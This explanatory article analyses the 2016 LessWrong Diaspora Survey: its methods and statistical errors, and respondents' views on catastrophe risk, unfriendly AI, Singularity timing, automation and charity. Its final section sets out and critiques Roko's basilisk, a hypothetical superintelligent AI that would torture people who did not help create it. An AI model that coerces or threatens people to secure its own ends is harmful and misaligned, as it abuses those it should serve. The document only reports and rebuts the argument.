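# The 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey and its findings on AI risk

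## How the survey was run, whom it reached and what was published

The 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey was an online questionnaire for readers of LessWrong, a web forum on human rationality, and of the blogs, forums and chat groups to which its community had spread. It was open from 24 March to 1 May 2016 and received 3,083 responses. Most of the questions were about the respondents' age, work, politics, mental health, reading and charitable giving. Others were about the future of artificial intelligence, the disasters most likely to kill most of humanity, and the community's disputes over AI risk. Respondents chose whether to take part, so their answers describe the opinions of one online community in 2016 and cannot be taken to represent those of experts or the public.

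### LessWrong and its diaspora

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, founded the forum LessWrong in 2009. Its core texts were the Sequences, his long series of essays on how to reason well. He had earlier co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and LessWrong users regularly discussed the subject. The site declined from around 2013, according to a short history on the EA Forum, a discussion board for the charity-minded effective altruism movement. Yudkowsky then turned mainly to writing fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, a regular contributor, moved most of his writing to his own blog, Slate Star Codex. By 2015 activity on LessWrong was a fraction of what it had been.

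In December 2015 the LessWrong user Vaniver assessed the state of the site in a post titled *LessWrong 2.0*. Only seven people had earned more than 100 karma, the points that users give one another by voting, in the previous thirty days. Vaniver's kinder explanation was that the site had served its purpose, since MIRI now had money and publicity and Yudkowsky could do research instead of writing essays to win support. The less kind one was that the founding members had said most of what they had to say about rationality by 2012, and nobody was sure which topics belonged on the site after that. The post quotes Alexander as saying that LessWrong was by then "pretty much diaspora all the way down". Vaniver leaned towards closing the forum to new posts and keeping it as an archive.

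The LessWrong community had been surveyed several times before 2016. A comment headed *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey* lists the site-wide censuses by the month in which their results appeared: 166 responses in May 2009, 1,090 in December 2011, 1,195 in December 2012, 1,636 in January 2014 and 1,503 in January 2015. Alexander ran the last of these, the 2014 census, and the 2016 survey drew about twice as many responses as it did.

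### Origin and fieldwork

A LessWrong user called ingres, who also posted as namespace, ran the 2016 survey. It began as market research for FortForecast, a website ingres was building for much the same audience as LessWrong's. ingres discussed the idea with another user, Elo, who was working on a revival of LessWrong and suggested that ingres might as well run the whole census. Most of the questions came from Alexander's 2014 questionnaire. ingres and the FortForecast team hosted the survey, while Elo collected suggestions in February and wrote the announcement, *Lesswrong 2016 Survey* (2016).

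The survey's commercial origin shaped the questionnaire, which included a block of questions about what was wrong with LessWrong and what people wanted from a successor. Of the 1,413 who gave a view on testing ideas against data, 78% wanted a successor to do more of it than LessWrong did. Of those asked about outside sources, 71% wanted more attention to them. ingres later admitted forgetting to ask what was good about the community, so the written comments lean heavily towards complaint.

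Elo told people to set aside 25 minutes, but the first part of the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (ingres, 2016) reported a median of about 40. The mean was 102 minutes, but the clock ran from opening the questionnaire to submitting it, so it included the hours (for some people perhaps days) when the survey sat in a forgotten browser tab. Dividing the reported total of 2,850 hours by the mean gives 1,674 people, so the timings cover only a little more than half of the 3,083 responses, presumably the ones that reached the last page. The software saved each page as people submitted it, so the 3,083 responses include many from people who gave up partway.

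The total of 3,083 may also include some people twice. A power cut took the survey down for about three hours, and one respondent with an unsaved questionnaire was told to open a new one and continue from the same place. The system also accepted multiple responses from one computer, as it did when one respondent's whole family used the same machine. Duplicates are unlikely to have changed the percentages much, but 3,083 is the number of records and only roughly the number of people.

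Anyone with the link could take part. Elo asked readers to pass it on to friends who "might be less connected but still hang around in associated circles", and a notice went up on the EA Forum on 3 April. There was no list of community members to sample from, so the survey has no response rate and no meaningful margin of error. If people who enjoy long questionnaires, or who care a great deal about the community's favourite subjects, were more likely to respond, they are over-represented among the 3,083 respondents, and a larger turnout alone would not correct that.

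ingres read the doubled turnout as a sign that the community had moved elsewhere and had not shrunk. That may well be true, but the turnout alone is weak evidence for it, because the organisers had also gone looking for people in more places.

### Who belongs to a diaspora?

Elo's announcement set off a small argument about the word "diaspora". One commenter offered to share the survey through Intentional Insights, a nonprofit that promotes rational thinking to a general audience. Another asked whom it would be shared with, arguing that a diaspora consists of people who once belonged somewhere and have since left, so answers from people who had never taken part in LessWrong would add noise to the survey.

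Several people disagreed. One pointed out that the descendants of emigrants belong to a diaspora too, and another would have counted a regular Slate Star Codex commenter who had never posted on LessWrong. Someone suggested that outsiders could serve as a control group. The objector replied that this works only if the questionnaire lets an analyst tell outsiders from other respondents, and that people skip questions and make mistakes. Elo said the survey was for everyone in LessWrong and its diaspora, and that anybody who had seen the post probably qualified.

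The objector had the stronger argument about method, but the answers suggest that the feared influx of outsiders did not happen. Of the 1,774 people who said how often they read LessWrong, 14 had never heard of it and another 70 never read it, together under 5%. People on the fringe of the community were far more common. Of those who described their use of the site, 54% read it but had never registered an account. 85% had not commented in the past year, and one in ten had not known that the Sequences existed. The largest group, 26%, had found LessWrong through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan novel, and 12% had found it through Slate Star Codex.

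The respondents were a narrow demographic group, with a median age of 26. Among those who answered each question, 83.5% gave their sex at birth as male, 86% were white and not Hispanic, and 54% lived in the United States. Three in ten worked in practical computing. One commenter from outside the United States said that so many of the opening questions were specific to Americans, such as those asking for school test scores, that the survey seemed meant for somebody else.

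### Where the respondents were active, and two kinds of percentage

One question listed some twenty communities and let people tick every one in which they were active. It drew answers from 1,950 people.

| Community | Active members | Share of all responses | Share of answerers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | 832 | 27.1% | 42.7% |
| LessWrong | 353 | 11.5% | 18.1% |
| Rationalist Tumblr | 350 | 11.4% | 17.9% |
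| r/rational (Reddit) | 274 | 8.9% | 14.1% |
| Hacker News | 252 | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| LessWrong meetups | 215 | 7.0% | 11.0% |

Slate Star Codex had more active members in the survey than LessWrong and Tumblr combined. Its lead in readership was even larger. Of those who answered a separate question, 64% read Slate Star Codex regularly, compared with 13% for LessWrong.

The two percentage columns use the same counts but different denominators. ingres published the lower figures, which divide by 3,070, the total after ingres had filtered out 13 responses. But 1,120 of those people didn't answer the membership question, and the lower figures in effect count them as inactive. For Slate Star Codex, dividing 832 by the 1,950 who did answer gives 43%. This is usually the more useful number, because people who quit the survey early didn't indicate whether they were active there. However, people with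 no community to name may have been more likely to skip the question, in which case 43% is somewhat too high.

The published results switch without notice between percentages of all 3,083 responses and percentages of those who answered the question. In ingres's first post, the 31% who were students are a share of all responses, while the 54% who lived in the United States are a share of those who answered. The post also mixes the two when ingres tries to explain a gap of 1.9 percentage points between the share of people whose sex at birth was female and the share who identified as women or as transgender men. Dividing the 57 people who had chosen "Other" as their gender by 3,083 gave 1.8%, and ingres considered the gap explained. But the gap was calculated from shares of those who answered, and on that base the 57 come to about 2.4%.

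When the survey asked whether people would consider rejoining LessWrong, 668 answered that they had never left, but only 353 called themselves active there. ingres guessed that many had read the question as being about the community and not the website, and checked how many people went to meetups without being active on the site. There were 139, who could account for a little under half of the gap, leaving about a quarter of the 668 unexplained.

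### How answers fell off

The 2016 survey was long, and long questionnaires lose respondents. Elo had seen this pattern in the 2014 data and attributed it to where a question appears and whether people feel like answering it. The least answered question in 2014 asked for a link to a favourite LessWrong post, and the second least answered asked respondents to measure their fingers with a ruler.

In 2016 about 2,420 people gave their sex at birth, leaving that question blank in more than a fifth of the records. About 2,060 described how they used LessWrong, and 1,950 answered the membership question. By the probability questions the number had fallen to about 1,600, and 1,577 picked the disaster they thought most likely to kill over 90% of humanity. Only 1,023 people stated an income, which reflects reluctance to answer rather than fatigue.

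Most of the questions on AI and catastrophe came late in the survey, so their results are based on roughly half of the 3,083 responses. People still answering after half an hour were probably more attached to the community than those who had left, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### What ingres published

The first results were out by 2 May 2016, the day after the survey closed. Readers immediately complained that the summary counted non-answers, listing respondents as 66% male, 12% female and 22% unknown, so ingres issued versions with and without them. Four analysis posts followed, the last on 10 September. The first was on demographics, the second on the use of LessWrong and its successors, the third on mental health, reading habits and Roko's basilisk (a thought experiment about a vengeful future AI), and the fourth on politics, probabilities, the future and charity. The Python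 code behind the posts, which ran to more than 4,000 lines, was also public.

The legal status of the questions had been unclear because Alexander had written most of them and ingres the rest. The two agreed to release them under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse them, and ingres posted a machine-readable copy for whoever ran the next census.

Elo had promised that a person's answers would go into the public file only with that person's consent. The organisers would remove dates, internet addresses and anything marked private, and would scramble the order of the rows. Scrambling was sensible because people traditionally announce in the comments that they have taken the survey, and the order of the comments might otherwise have revealed whose row was whose. As a further precaution, one respondent used a random number to decide how long to wait before commenting.

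The public file therefore contains fewer respondents than the survey had. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* (2016) covers 2,565 respondents, which is probably the number of rows in the file. If so, 518 records, or 17%, are missing, and most of them seem to belong to people who stopped early. ingres, working from the full data, counted 48 respondents who had signed up for cryonics (the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival), and the Foundation still found 47. Other figures recomputed from the public file are likely to differ slightly from ingres's too.

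### Decoys and errors

ingres had planted three false options to catch people who tick everything. FortForecast, which did not yet exist as a community, appeared in the list of communities; an invented blog called *Bayesed and Confused* appeared among the blogs, and an invented story called *Synthesis* among the stories. Four people claimed to be active on FortForecast. Three of them, as somebody noticed, had also divided nearly the whole catalogue of psychiatric diagnoses among themselves. Two people said they read the invented blog regularly, and 34 more that they read it sometimes or rarely, which together makes 2% of those who answered. Careless or joking answers were evidently rare, but a result that depends on a few dozen people deserves suspicion.

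Another check asked for the probability that a fair coin lands heads. The mean answer was 49.8%.

Filtering out the 13 responses changed little. In the fourth part of the analysis, ingres used unfiltered membership counts, which gave Slate Star Codex 837 active members and LessWrong 354. The filtered counts are 832 and 353. Small mismatches between the posts mostly come from this difference in filtering.

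Programming errors did more damage. One output file gave the average age of a group of readers as 2.4 years. Another showed that nobody would have a child genetically modified for improvement, which a reader noticed was wrong because they remembered answering "yes". ingres never found the bug and counted the answers by hand instead, which gave 67.8%. The first draft of the demographics post also overstated the share of women among active LessWrong members and meetup-goers, because ingres had divided the number of women by the number of men. The corrected figure is 13.4%.

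Some questions had flaws that code could not repair. Several calibration questions, which ask for a guess and then for the chance that the guess is right, didn't at first say how close the guess had to be. Someone who knows only that Genghis Khan was born in the twelfth century, and who guesses 1150, should be 1% sure of having the exact year but almost certain of being within fifty years. ingres added ranges on the second day and planned to treat the earlier answers separately, but could not get the data into a usable form, and another user, Houshalter, did the analysis. Other questions told people to leave the box blank if they thought an event would never happen, so a blank could mean either "never" or that the person hadn't reached the question. ingres listed this among the things to fix next time.

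The survey data were public, so readers could correct each other. In the comments on the first analysis post, one reader repeated a friend's claim that every transgender man and woman in the survey was bisexual. Another ran a few lines of code on the data and found 14 who had answered "homosexual" and one who had answered "heterosexual".

### A re-use from outside

The Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes research on preserving brains after death, analyzed the survey's answers on cryonics. Its analyst scored each person's interest from 0 to 5, leaving out those who had never thought about it. Interest was higher among people who worked with computers and lower among those in biology and neuroscience. Richer people were slightly less interested according to the rank correlation (−0.13), but the ordinary correlation with income (−0.045) was too weak to distinguish from chance.

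The Foundation also estimated that cryonics sign-ups were about 50,000 times more common among respondents than in the world at large. The share who had signed up depends on the base used. The Foundation's 47 sign-ups are 1.8% of its 2,565 respondents, while ingres's 48 are 2.9% of the 1,654 who answered the question. Both rates are far above the general population's, but self-selection could explain some of the difference, since people who have signed up have more reason than most to complete a survey that asks about cryonics.

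## What respondents expected from AI and which catastrophe they thought most likely

Respondents disagreed widely about which disaster was most likely to kill most of humanity. Unfriendly AI, the survey's label for a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare, came third, behind bioengineered pandemics and nuclear war. Other questions covered humanity's chances of reaching 2100, the date of the Singularity (a supposed point at which AI improves so fast that life changes beyond prediction) and the loss of jobs to automation. ingres never asked respondents directly how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, and their estimate can't be calculated from the published figures.

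### The most likely catastrophe

The survey asked which disaster was "most likely to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity before the year 2100". Respondents could choose one, and 1,577 people answered.

| Disaster | Respondents | Share of answerers |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic (bioengineered) | 355 | 22.5% |
| Nuclear war | 326 | 20.7% |
| Unfriendly AI | 271 | 17.2% |
| Environmental collapse (including global warming) | 252 | 16.0% |
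| Economic or political collapse | 136 | 8.6% |
| Pandemic (natural) | 120 | 7.6% |
| Asteroid strike | 64 | 4.1% |
| Other | 35 | 2.2% |
| Nanotech / grey goo (runaway self-copying machines) | 18 | 1.1% |

(ingres printed 20.6% for nuclear war, but 326 out of 1,577 rounds to 20.7%.)

The 17.2% for unfriendly AI is the share of respondents who chose it as the most likely catastrophe, not the probability they gave it. A respondent who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing over 90% of humanity by 2100, and that everything else on the list is less likely, would choose unfriendly AI. So would a respondent who puts the chance for AI at 60%, and each would add one to the 271. A third respondent who gives AI a 20% chance and a bioengineered pandemic 25% would add nothing to the AI count, despite giving AI twenty times the probability that the first respondent did.

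A first-choice question shows which danger each person ranks first, but not how large they think any of the dangers are. The published list also has no option for people who thought all of these disasters negligible, so they had to choose the least negligible one, write something under "other" or skip the question.

Grace (2017), in *AI hopes and fears in numbers*, reported on a question that measures how worried respondents were. Her survey asked 355 machine learning researchers to each divide their probability among good and bad outcomes of advanced AI. An analyst can average these probabilities, but when a survey asks only for a first choice, the analyst can only count how many respondents picked each option.

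The ranking also depends on how ingres divided the options. Two of them were pandemics, which together drew 475 people, or 30%, so a single pandemic option would have led by a wide margin instead of a narrow one. Some categories also overlap, so respondents had to decide which of several connected events to count as the catastrophe. For example, political collapse could start a nuclear war, and a hostile AI might kill people with an engineered virus.

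One reader of the results doubted that several of the popular choices could kill 90% of humanity. The reader recalled a worst-case estimate that nuclear war at the height of the Cold War would have killed about 40%, and questioned how political collapse could kill 90% of the world when the Syrian civil war had killed about 3% of that country's population. Another user replied that most deaths from a nuclear war would come from nuclear winter, poisoned farmland and the end of world trade, and that newer climate models suggested the cold would last for years. The first reader eventually conceded that 90% might be plausible for nuclear war. The exchange suggests that respondents may have differed over whether to count such indirect deaths, both among those who chose the same option and among those who rejected it.

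The 90% threshold had already drawn an objection in the comments on *Lesswrong 2016 Survey*. One respondent thought it too high for an existential risk, since losing about 75% of humanity would probably be enough to stop civilisation from recovering. Someone answered that the Black Death had killed about half of Europe without destroying its institutions, and that a quarter of the present population would be plenty to carry on with. The reply was that modern societies depend on power grids, chip factories and finance as medieval Europe did not, and that the survivors might lack the cheap energy to rebuild them. A long argument about peak oil followed. The only defence of the wording was that the objector was perhaps right, but "we have to draw a baseline somewhere".

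The 90% threshold probably affected AI's place in the ranking. People who worry about unfriendly AI tend to imagine it killing everyone or nearly everyone, so a lower threshold would add little to their estimate. Nuclear war or environmental collapse could kill 75% of humanity in many scenarios where it would not kill 90%. With the threshold at 75%, some of the 271 might well have picked one of those instead. On the other hand, the question left out any future in which an AI takes power and most people survive, which some respondents may have feared more than a pandemic.

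Half of those who gave a year for the Singularity said 2080 or later. The most common answer was 2100, which was also the deadline in the catastrophe question. Someone who answered 2100 thought the Singularity, if it came, was as likely to come after that year as before it. They could consider AI the greatest danger humanity will ever face and still pick nuclear war as the most likely catastrophe before 2100.

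### The chance of reaching 2100

Respondents also estimated how likely humanity was to reach 2100 "without any catastrophe that wipes out more than 90% of humanity". The mean answer was 76.3%, and the median and the most common answer were both 80%. Answers varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. There were 1,455 answers, calculated by dividing their published sum by their mean.

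Respondents put the chance of a catastrophe, from all causes combined, at about 24% on average, with a median of 20%. These are the survey's only figures for the overall risk.

Multiplying the 24% estimated chance of a catastrophe by the 17% of respondents who thought AI the most likely cause gives about 4%. This would be the community's estimate of AI risk only if every respondent assigned their whole catastrophe estimate to their first choice, and if those who picked AI were, on average, exactly as pessimistic as everyone else.

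Neither is likely, and the result can be badly wrong if they fail. Imagine three communities of 100 people. In each, 17 people pick AI, and the average chance of a catastrophe is 24%.

| Imaginary community | The 17 who pick AI | The 83 who pick something else | Average chance of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pickers are very pessimistic | 80% chance of catastrophe, all of it from AI | 12.5% chance, none of it from AI | 13.6% |
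| AI pickers are very optimistic | 5% chance of catastrophe, 2% from AI | 28% chance, none of it from AI | 0.3% |
| AI is everybody's first or second worry | 24% chance of catastrophe, 10% from AI | 24% chance, 8% from AI | 8.3% |

Multiplying gives 4% for all three, but the true averages range from 0.3% to 13.6%, and one could construct more extreme cases.

Anyone with the public data file could compare the survival estimates of respondents who picked AI as the most likely catastrophe with those of everyone else. This would show whether they were unusually pessimistic, but not how much of anyone's pessimism was about AI.

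The previous census offers some indirect evidence on this point. In *2014 Survey Results*, people who agreed more strongly with MIRI's mission gave humanity slightly lower odds of survival, with a correlation of −0.17. The average answer was 72%, which makes sense only as a probability of survival, so the correlation runs in the expected direction. The write-up called the result weird because it took the variable to measure belief in catastrophe. The correlation is weak, and agreeing with MIRI's mission isn't the same as picking AI from a list of catastrophes.

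The survival figures also have problems. One respondent reported giving "self-conscious nonsense numbers" for most of the probabilities because they had no model to derive them from. Another found it strange to give anything other than 0% or 100% for things that nobody can observe, and went by gut feeling in the end. ingres said the probability and calibration sections had probably received the least effort, and hoped to replace them with questions in the style of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting.

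Also, ingres's code may have treated answers of zero as blanks. The sums and means imply 1,439 answers on whether intelligent life exists elsewhere in the universe, but only 927 on supernatural events and 807 on whether any revealed religion is true. A community of atheists would be expected to answer zero often on the last two questions, so dropped zeros are the simplest explanation for the missing answers. This hardly matters for the survival question, because few people can have given humanity no chance of reaching 2100. Twenty such answers would lower the mean by about one point.

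### The year of the Singularity

The survey question that came closest to a forecast of AI progress was "By what year do you think the Singularity will occur?" Respondents were to assume that it would happen at some point and give the year it was as likely to happen before as after. Those who thought it "so unlikely you don't even want to condition on it" were to leave the box empty. The median answer was 2080.

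The mean answer was about the year 81 quadrillion, which is several million times the present age of the universe. The data still included the silly answers, as ingres noted, and the published figures are detailed enough to show how many of them it took to raise the mean that far.

The answers add up to just over 10²⁰. Dividing that by the mean gives the number of people who answered:

10²⁰ ÷ (8.11 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 1,233

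A sum so close to a round power of ten suggests that one person typed a 1 followed by twenty zeros. The standard deviation confirms it. If one answer is enormous and the other 1,232 are tiny by comparison, the standard deviation is the enormous answer divided by the square root of the number of answers:

10²⁰ ÷ √1,233 ≈ 2.848 × 10¹⁸

ingres published 2.848 × 10¹⁸. Two people who had each typed half of 10²⁰ would have produced the same mean, but a standard deviation of only about 2.0 × 10¹⁸. So a single entry accounts for both of the absurd figures.

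Deleting the largest answer would not fix the mean. The remaining 1,232 answers add up to about 5.9 billion, which gives a mean of about the year 4.8 million. The same number of answers around 2100 would add up to only about 2.6 million, so the data must contain at least one more joke. *2014 Survey Results* had also found that the mean depended almost entirely on which stupid answers one deleted, while the median hardly moved.

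Extreme answers don't distort the median. It is the 617th of the 1,233 answers when they are put in order, so it would be the same whether the largest answer were 2200 or 10²⁰.

The survey did not define the Singularity, so even a sound median is of limited use if respondents were predicting different events. Some people use the word for an AI that rapidly redesigns itself, others for any machine smarter than humans, and others for the point beyond which nobody can predict anything. These could be decades apart. One respondent who accepted the idea of an intelligence explosion still left every question about the Singularity blank because they considered the term too vague to discuss coherently. ingres later listed adding a definition as an improvement for the next survey.

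Under the survey's instructions, that respondent's blank meant that the Singularity was very unlikely. At least 344 people picked a disaster but gave no year for the Singularity, and they may have thought it improbable, found the word meaningless or had no idea. In the comments, another respondent complained about a question that treated a blank as a prediction of the infinitely far future, which counted people with no opinion as having one. Someone else advised entering a year such as "−1" or "0" instead of leaving the Singularity question blank. Anyone who did so put a false early date into the data. In the notes for the next survey's organizer, ingres quoted the engineer Julian Bigelow: "Absence of a signal should never be used as a signal."

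Because the question asked respondents to suppose that the Singularity will happen, the median answer of 2080 doesn't measure how likely they thought it was. Someone almost certain that it will happen, probably around 2060, should give the same answer as someone who gives it a 5% chance of ever happening but thinks it would come around 2060 if it did. The median isn't a predicted date for a disaster either, since many people on LessWrong hoped that a Singularity would go well.

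AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed machine learning researchers in the same year and defined its terms more carefully than the LessWrong survey did. Its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gave participants a definition of "high-level machine intelligence" before asking when it would arrive. The questionnaire, preserved as *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, also defined "full automation of labor" as the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked participants how many years it would take for the chance of this to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Participants did not have to assume that it would happen, and the three answers together show how unsure each person was.

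### Automation and the end of work

The survey had four questions about machines taking people's jobs. None mentioned AI by name, but the answers show what respondents expected from automation short of a Singularity or a catastrophe.

One question asked whether "the Luddite's Fallacy", economists' name for the belief that labour-saving machines cause lasting unemployment, was an actual fallacy. Of 1,432 people, 69% said it was not, which ingres took as a sign of widespread worry about technological unemployment. That may be right, but the question was confusing, because someone who thinks the Luddites were wrong about looms in the 1810s but would be right about robots in the 2040s could have answered either way.

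Respondents then gave the year by which most people in their country would have trouble finding work because of automation. The median and the most common answer were both 2050, thirty years before the median for the Singularity. The mean was 2103, with a standard deviation of 1,180 years, so there were extreme answers here too, although a single answer near the year 40,000 would be enough to explain most of that spread.

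Only 1,048 people gave a year, and this was one of the questions on which a blank could mean "never". At least 475 people gave no year but answered the next question on automation. If all of them meant "never", the median for the whole group would be later than 2050, at the year by which about 73% of the dated answers fell. If they all just skipped the question, the median is still 2050. The published figures do not show how many meant "never". The thirty-year gap between 2050 and the Singularity date is also uncertain, because different people may have left each question blank.

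Of 1,523 respondents, 81% thought the "end of work" would be a good thing and 19% did not. They could answer only yes or no, so they could not say that it would depend on who owned the machines.

The survey asked respondents what their two biggest worries would be if machines ended all or almost all employment, and their main concern was ownership.

| Worry | Respondents | Published percentage | Likely share of answerers |
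|---|---|---|---|
| The rich take everything and leave the rest in poverty | 1,066 | 34.7% | 70–84% |
| People need work to feel fulfilled | 543 | 17.7% | 36–43% |
| People idle about in destructive ways | 513 | 16.7% | 34–40% |
| Machines don't need people, who starve or are killed | 416 | 13.6% | 27–33% |

The published percentages are shares of all responses, and ingres did not publish the number of people who answered. The four counts add up to 2,538, which would mean 1,269 people if each picked two of these worries. If everyone who answered the previous question also answered this one, the number would be 1,523. The last column shows the range of percentages these two totals give. With either total, at least a quarter of those who answered named the fear that machines would not need us.

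More respondents chose the worry that "The machines won't need us, and we'll starve to death or be otherwise liquidated" (416) than picked unfriendly AI as the most likely catastrophe (271), but the two numbers measure different things. The worry assumes that machines have already taken nearly all the jobs, and it has no deadline and does not require 90% of humanity to die. It also combines two fates that call for different remedies. People could starve because nobody pays them any longer, even if the machines do exactly what their owners want, or they could die because the machines have goals of their own.

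The question told respondents to pick two worries, but ingres admitted that it should have said up to two. People who worried only about the rich had to name a second concern, and the many who thought the end of work would be a good thing had to name two even if they had none. Some of the 416 who chose the machines probably did so only to reach two answers.

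## Attitudes to AI-risk work and to Roko's basilisk

Although 17% of respondents thought unfriendly AI the most likely catastrophe, few wanted to read more about AI. The survey asked what a successor to LessWrong should do differently. Of the 1,459 people who gave a view on its focus on AI, 31% wanted less than LessWrong had, 56% wanted the same and 13% wanted more. AI was the only item on the list for which people who wanted less outnumbered those who wanted more by a clear margin.

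ingres concluded that people wanted a site with less about AI and AI risk. That describes the balance among those who wanted a change, but 69% wanted at least as much AI as before. The answers also don't show why anyone wanted less. Some may have thought the subject was nonsense, while others may have thought it important but out of place on a forum about reasoning.

One reader re-analysed the complaints about LessWrong, comparing people who had both read the site and commented on it with everyone else. The commenters had more complaints on average, but a smaller share of their complaints were about the focus on AI and a larger share about jargon. The reader ran no statistical tests. If the pattern is real, the wish for less discussion of AI may have come mainly from people less involved in the community, though people bored by AI may have been less likely to start commenting.

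Complaints about the amount of AI content on LessWrong continued after the survey. In a later post, *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days*, the site's team considered ranking posts about rationality higher or giving AI posts less prominence. It also planned to make the filters easier to find so readers could choose for themselves.

### Donations to MIRI and other charities

The survey also asked how much people had given to particular charities in the past year. ingres published the total and mean for each, which together give the number of donors.

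| Recipient | Total | Donors | Mean | Median | Largest gift was at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation (mosquito nets) | $483,900 | 254 | $1,905 | $300 | $29,100 |
| Existential-risk charities other than MIRI and CFAR | $169,300 | 85 | $1,992 | $200 | $44,100 |
| MIRI | $141,800 | 100 | $1,418 | $100 | $21,500 |
| Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning | $127,100 | 40 | $3,178 | $150 | $54,700 |
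| Charities combating global warming | $13,000 | 53 | $246 | $100 | $770 |
| Charities combating nuclear risk | $491 | 6 | $82 | $75 | $120 |

The donations did not follow the ranking of catastrophes. Nuclear war ranked second, but six donors gave a total of only $491 to charities working against it. MIRI received almost 290 times as much. Some of the $169,300 given to other existential-risk charities may have gone to work on nuclear weapons or pandemics, and some to other AI groups. MIRI's ties to LessWrong also gave it an advantage with this audience.

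The means are a poor guide to what a typical donor gave. Half of MIRI's hundred donors gave $100 or less, for a combined total of at most $5,000 of the $141,800. The other fifty gave an average of more than $2,700 each.

The last column of the table comes from the published standard deviations, which make it possible to work out the sum of the squared gifts. No gift is bigger than the largest one, so the sum of the squares can't exceed the largest gift multiplied by the total. For MIRI this gives:

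largest gift ≥ sum of squared gifts ÷ total ≈ 3,056 million ÷ 141,793 ≈ $21,550

One person accounts for at least 15% of the money reported for MIRI, and one for at least 43% of the money reported for CFAR. The malaria total depends much less on any single donor, because it has more donors and its largest gift could be as little as 6% of the total.

ingres warned that a single liar could ruin the donation figures, and explained the warning when a reader asked about it. A respondent who claimed to believe in the basilisk and to have given MIRI a million dollars would probably be caught. A claim of $50,000 would be much harder to dismiss, particularly if the same person had invented a suitable education and job to go with it. Such an entry would raise MIRI's total by 35%. CFAR's total already contains a gift larger than that, and it may well be genuine, but nobody can check.

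The survey's mean of $1,418 is not suspicious in itself, because MIRI did have donors on this scale. According to a post on the EA Forum, 251 donors gave $589,248 in MIRI's 2016 fundraiser, an average of about $2,350.

### Roko's argument

A LessWrong user called Roko proposed the basilisk in July 2010. Its name comes from the mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument was supposed to put a person in danger. The account in LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk*, an article on the site's wiki, runs roughly as follows:

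1. People one day build a superintelligent AI that wants what is best for humanity. The sooner it exists, the more good it can do, so it would have liked people in its past to give everything they could to bring it about.
2. The AI can't reach back in time. But people who live before it can try to predict what it will do, and if they expect it to torture those who knew about it and didn't help, they have a reason to help.
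3. The prediction only has this effect if it is accurate, so the AI has to be the kind that really would carry out the threat.
4. The threat works only on people who have thought about it. Anyone who reads the argument therefore becomes a target.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. He used Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory to argue against another of Yudkowsky's ideas, that an AI should pursue what humanity would want on reflection. Under timeless decision theory, an agent considers that others may have accurately predicted its choice, and chooses as if it were also determining their prediction. Under standard causal decision theory, the argument fails at the third step, because once the AI exists, torturing people would waste resources without changing whether they had donated.

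Most LessWrong commenters rejected the argument. Yudkowsky thought it failed even under his own theory, because the victim would need detailed and reliable knowledge of how the AI reasons, which no human has. If the victim lacks that knowledge, the AI does best when people believe the threat but it never uses resources to carry it out. A blackmailer also has no reason to threaten someone who firmly refuses to give in.

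Yudkowsky nevertheless called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from the site for several years. He later wrote that he had never thought the argument correct, but had feared that some variant of it might work and saw no benefit to anyone in spreading it. Editors of RationalWiki, a site often critical of LessWrong, concluded from the ban that LessWrong's users really believed in the basilisk, and a 2014 article in the magazine *Slate* suggested that belief in it might be a "referendum on autism". As the LessWrong article points out, the ban was the only evidence these critics had of what users believed.

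Alexander had declined to include a question about the basilisk in an earlier census, saying he didn't want to dwell on a dead topic. One user replied that others would bring it up anyway, and argued that the community needed a figure to show critics. In 2016, ingres added a whole section on the basilisk, reasoning that one or two questions would only give people something new to speculate about.

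### How many people believed it?

Of the 2,077 people who answered a question about whether they knew what Roko's basilisk was, 73% knew, 8% had only heard of it and 19% had never heard of it. Only a fifth of those who said where they had read the argument named Roko's post, and almost as many named RationalWiki. RationalWiki's editors had long taken the argument as an advertisement for Yudkowsky's AI work, but Roko had meant it as a criticism. Respondents who accepted or rejected "the argument" may therefore have had different arguments in mind.

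The survey then asked whether the argument was correct.

| Answer | Respondents | Share of answerers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75 | 5.1% |
| Yes, but its logical conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 339 | 23.1% |
| No | 1,055 | 71.8% |

The middle answer is hard to interpret. ingres took it to mean that the argument is "structurally correct", which would fit someone who thinks the conclusion follows from the premises but one of the premises is false. Adding the people who chose this answer to the 75 would give 28%, but they explicitly said that the conclusions don't apply.

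ingres had expected no more than a couple of percent to answer "yes", and called the 5% the survey's biggest surprise. The true figure could be lower, because a few percent of people in any survey will agree to almost anything. Alexander called this the lizardman constant, after the roughly 4% of Americans who told a pollster that lizard people run the world. ingres regretted not having asked, as a control, whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus. Eight of the 75 had also said earlier that they had heard of the basilisk but didn't know what it was. Without them the share drops to 4.6%. The survey's decoy options don't reduce it much further, because only one of the 75 claimed to have read the invented story.

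Answers to another question give a stronger reason to doubt the 5%. Respondents were asked whether thought experiments like the basilisk are dangerous, and they could attribute the danger to decision theory, to social effects such as use by a cult, or to both. Roko's argument says the danger comes from decision theory, but only 36 of the 75 people who called the argument correct saw a danger of that kind. The other 39 either hadn't thought it through, were joking or meant something else by "correct". The 36 who answered consistently make up about 2.5% of those who answered the question on correctness.

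On the other hand, believers may have hidden their belief to avoid ridicule. Eight people refused to say whether they had heard of the basilisk but answered the question on depression that came straight after the section. Even if all eight were believers, the share would rise only to 5.6%. Believers could also have claimed never to have heard of it, and ingres had no way to count them. ingres doubted that there were many, because ingres had met quite a few LessWrong users and was fairly sure that none would call the argument correct and that all would be offended by the question. But if the question is that offensive, a believer would have good reason to lie.

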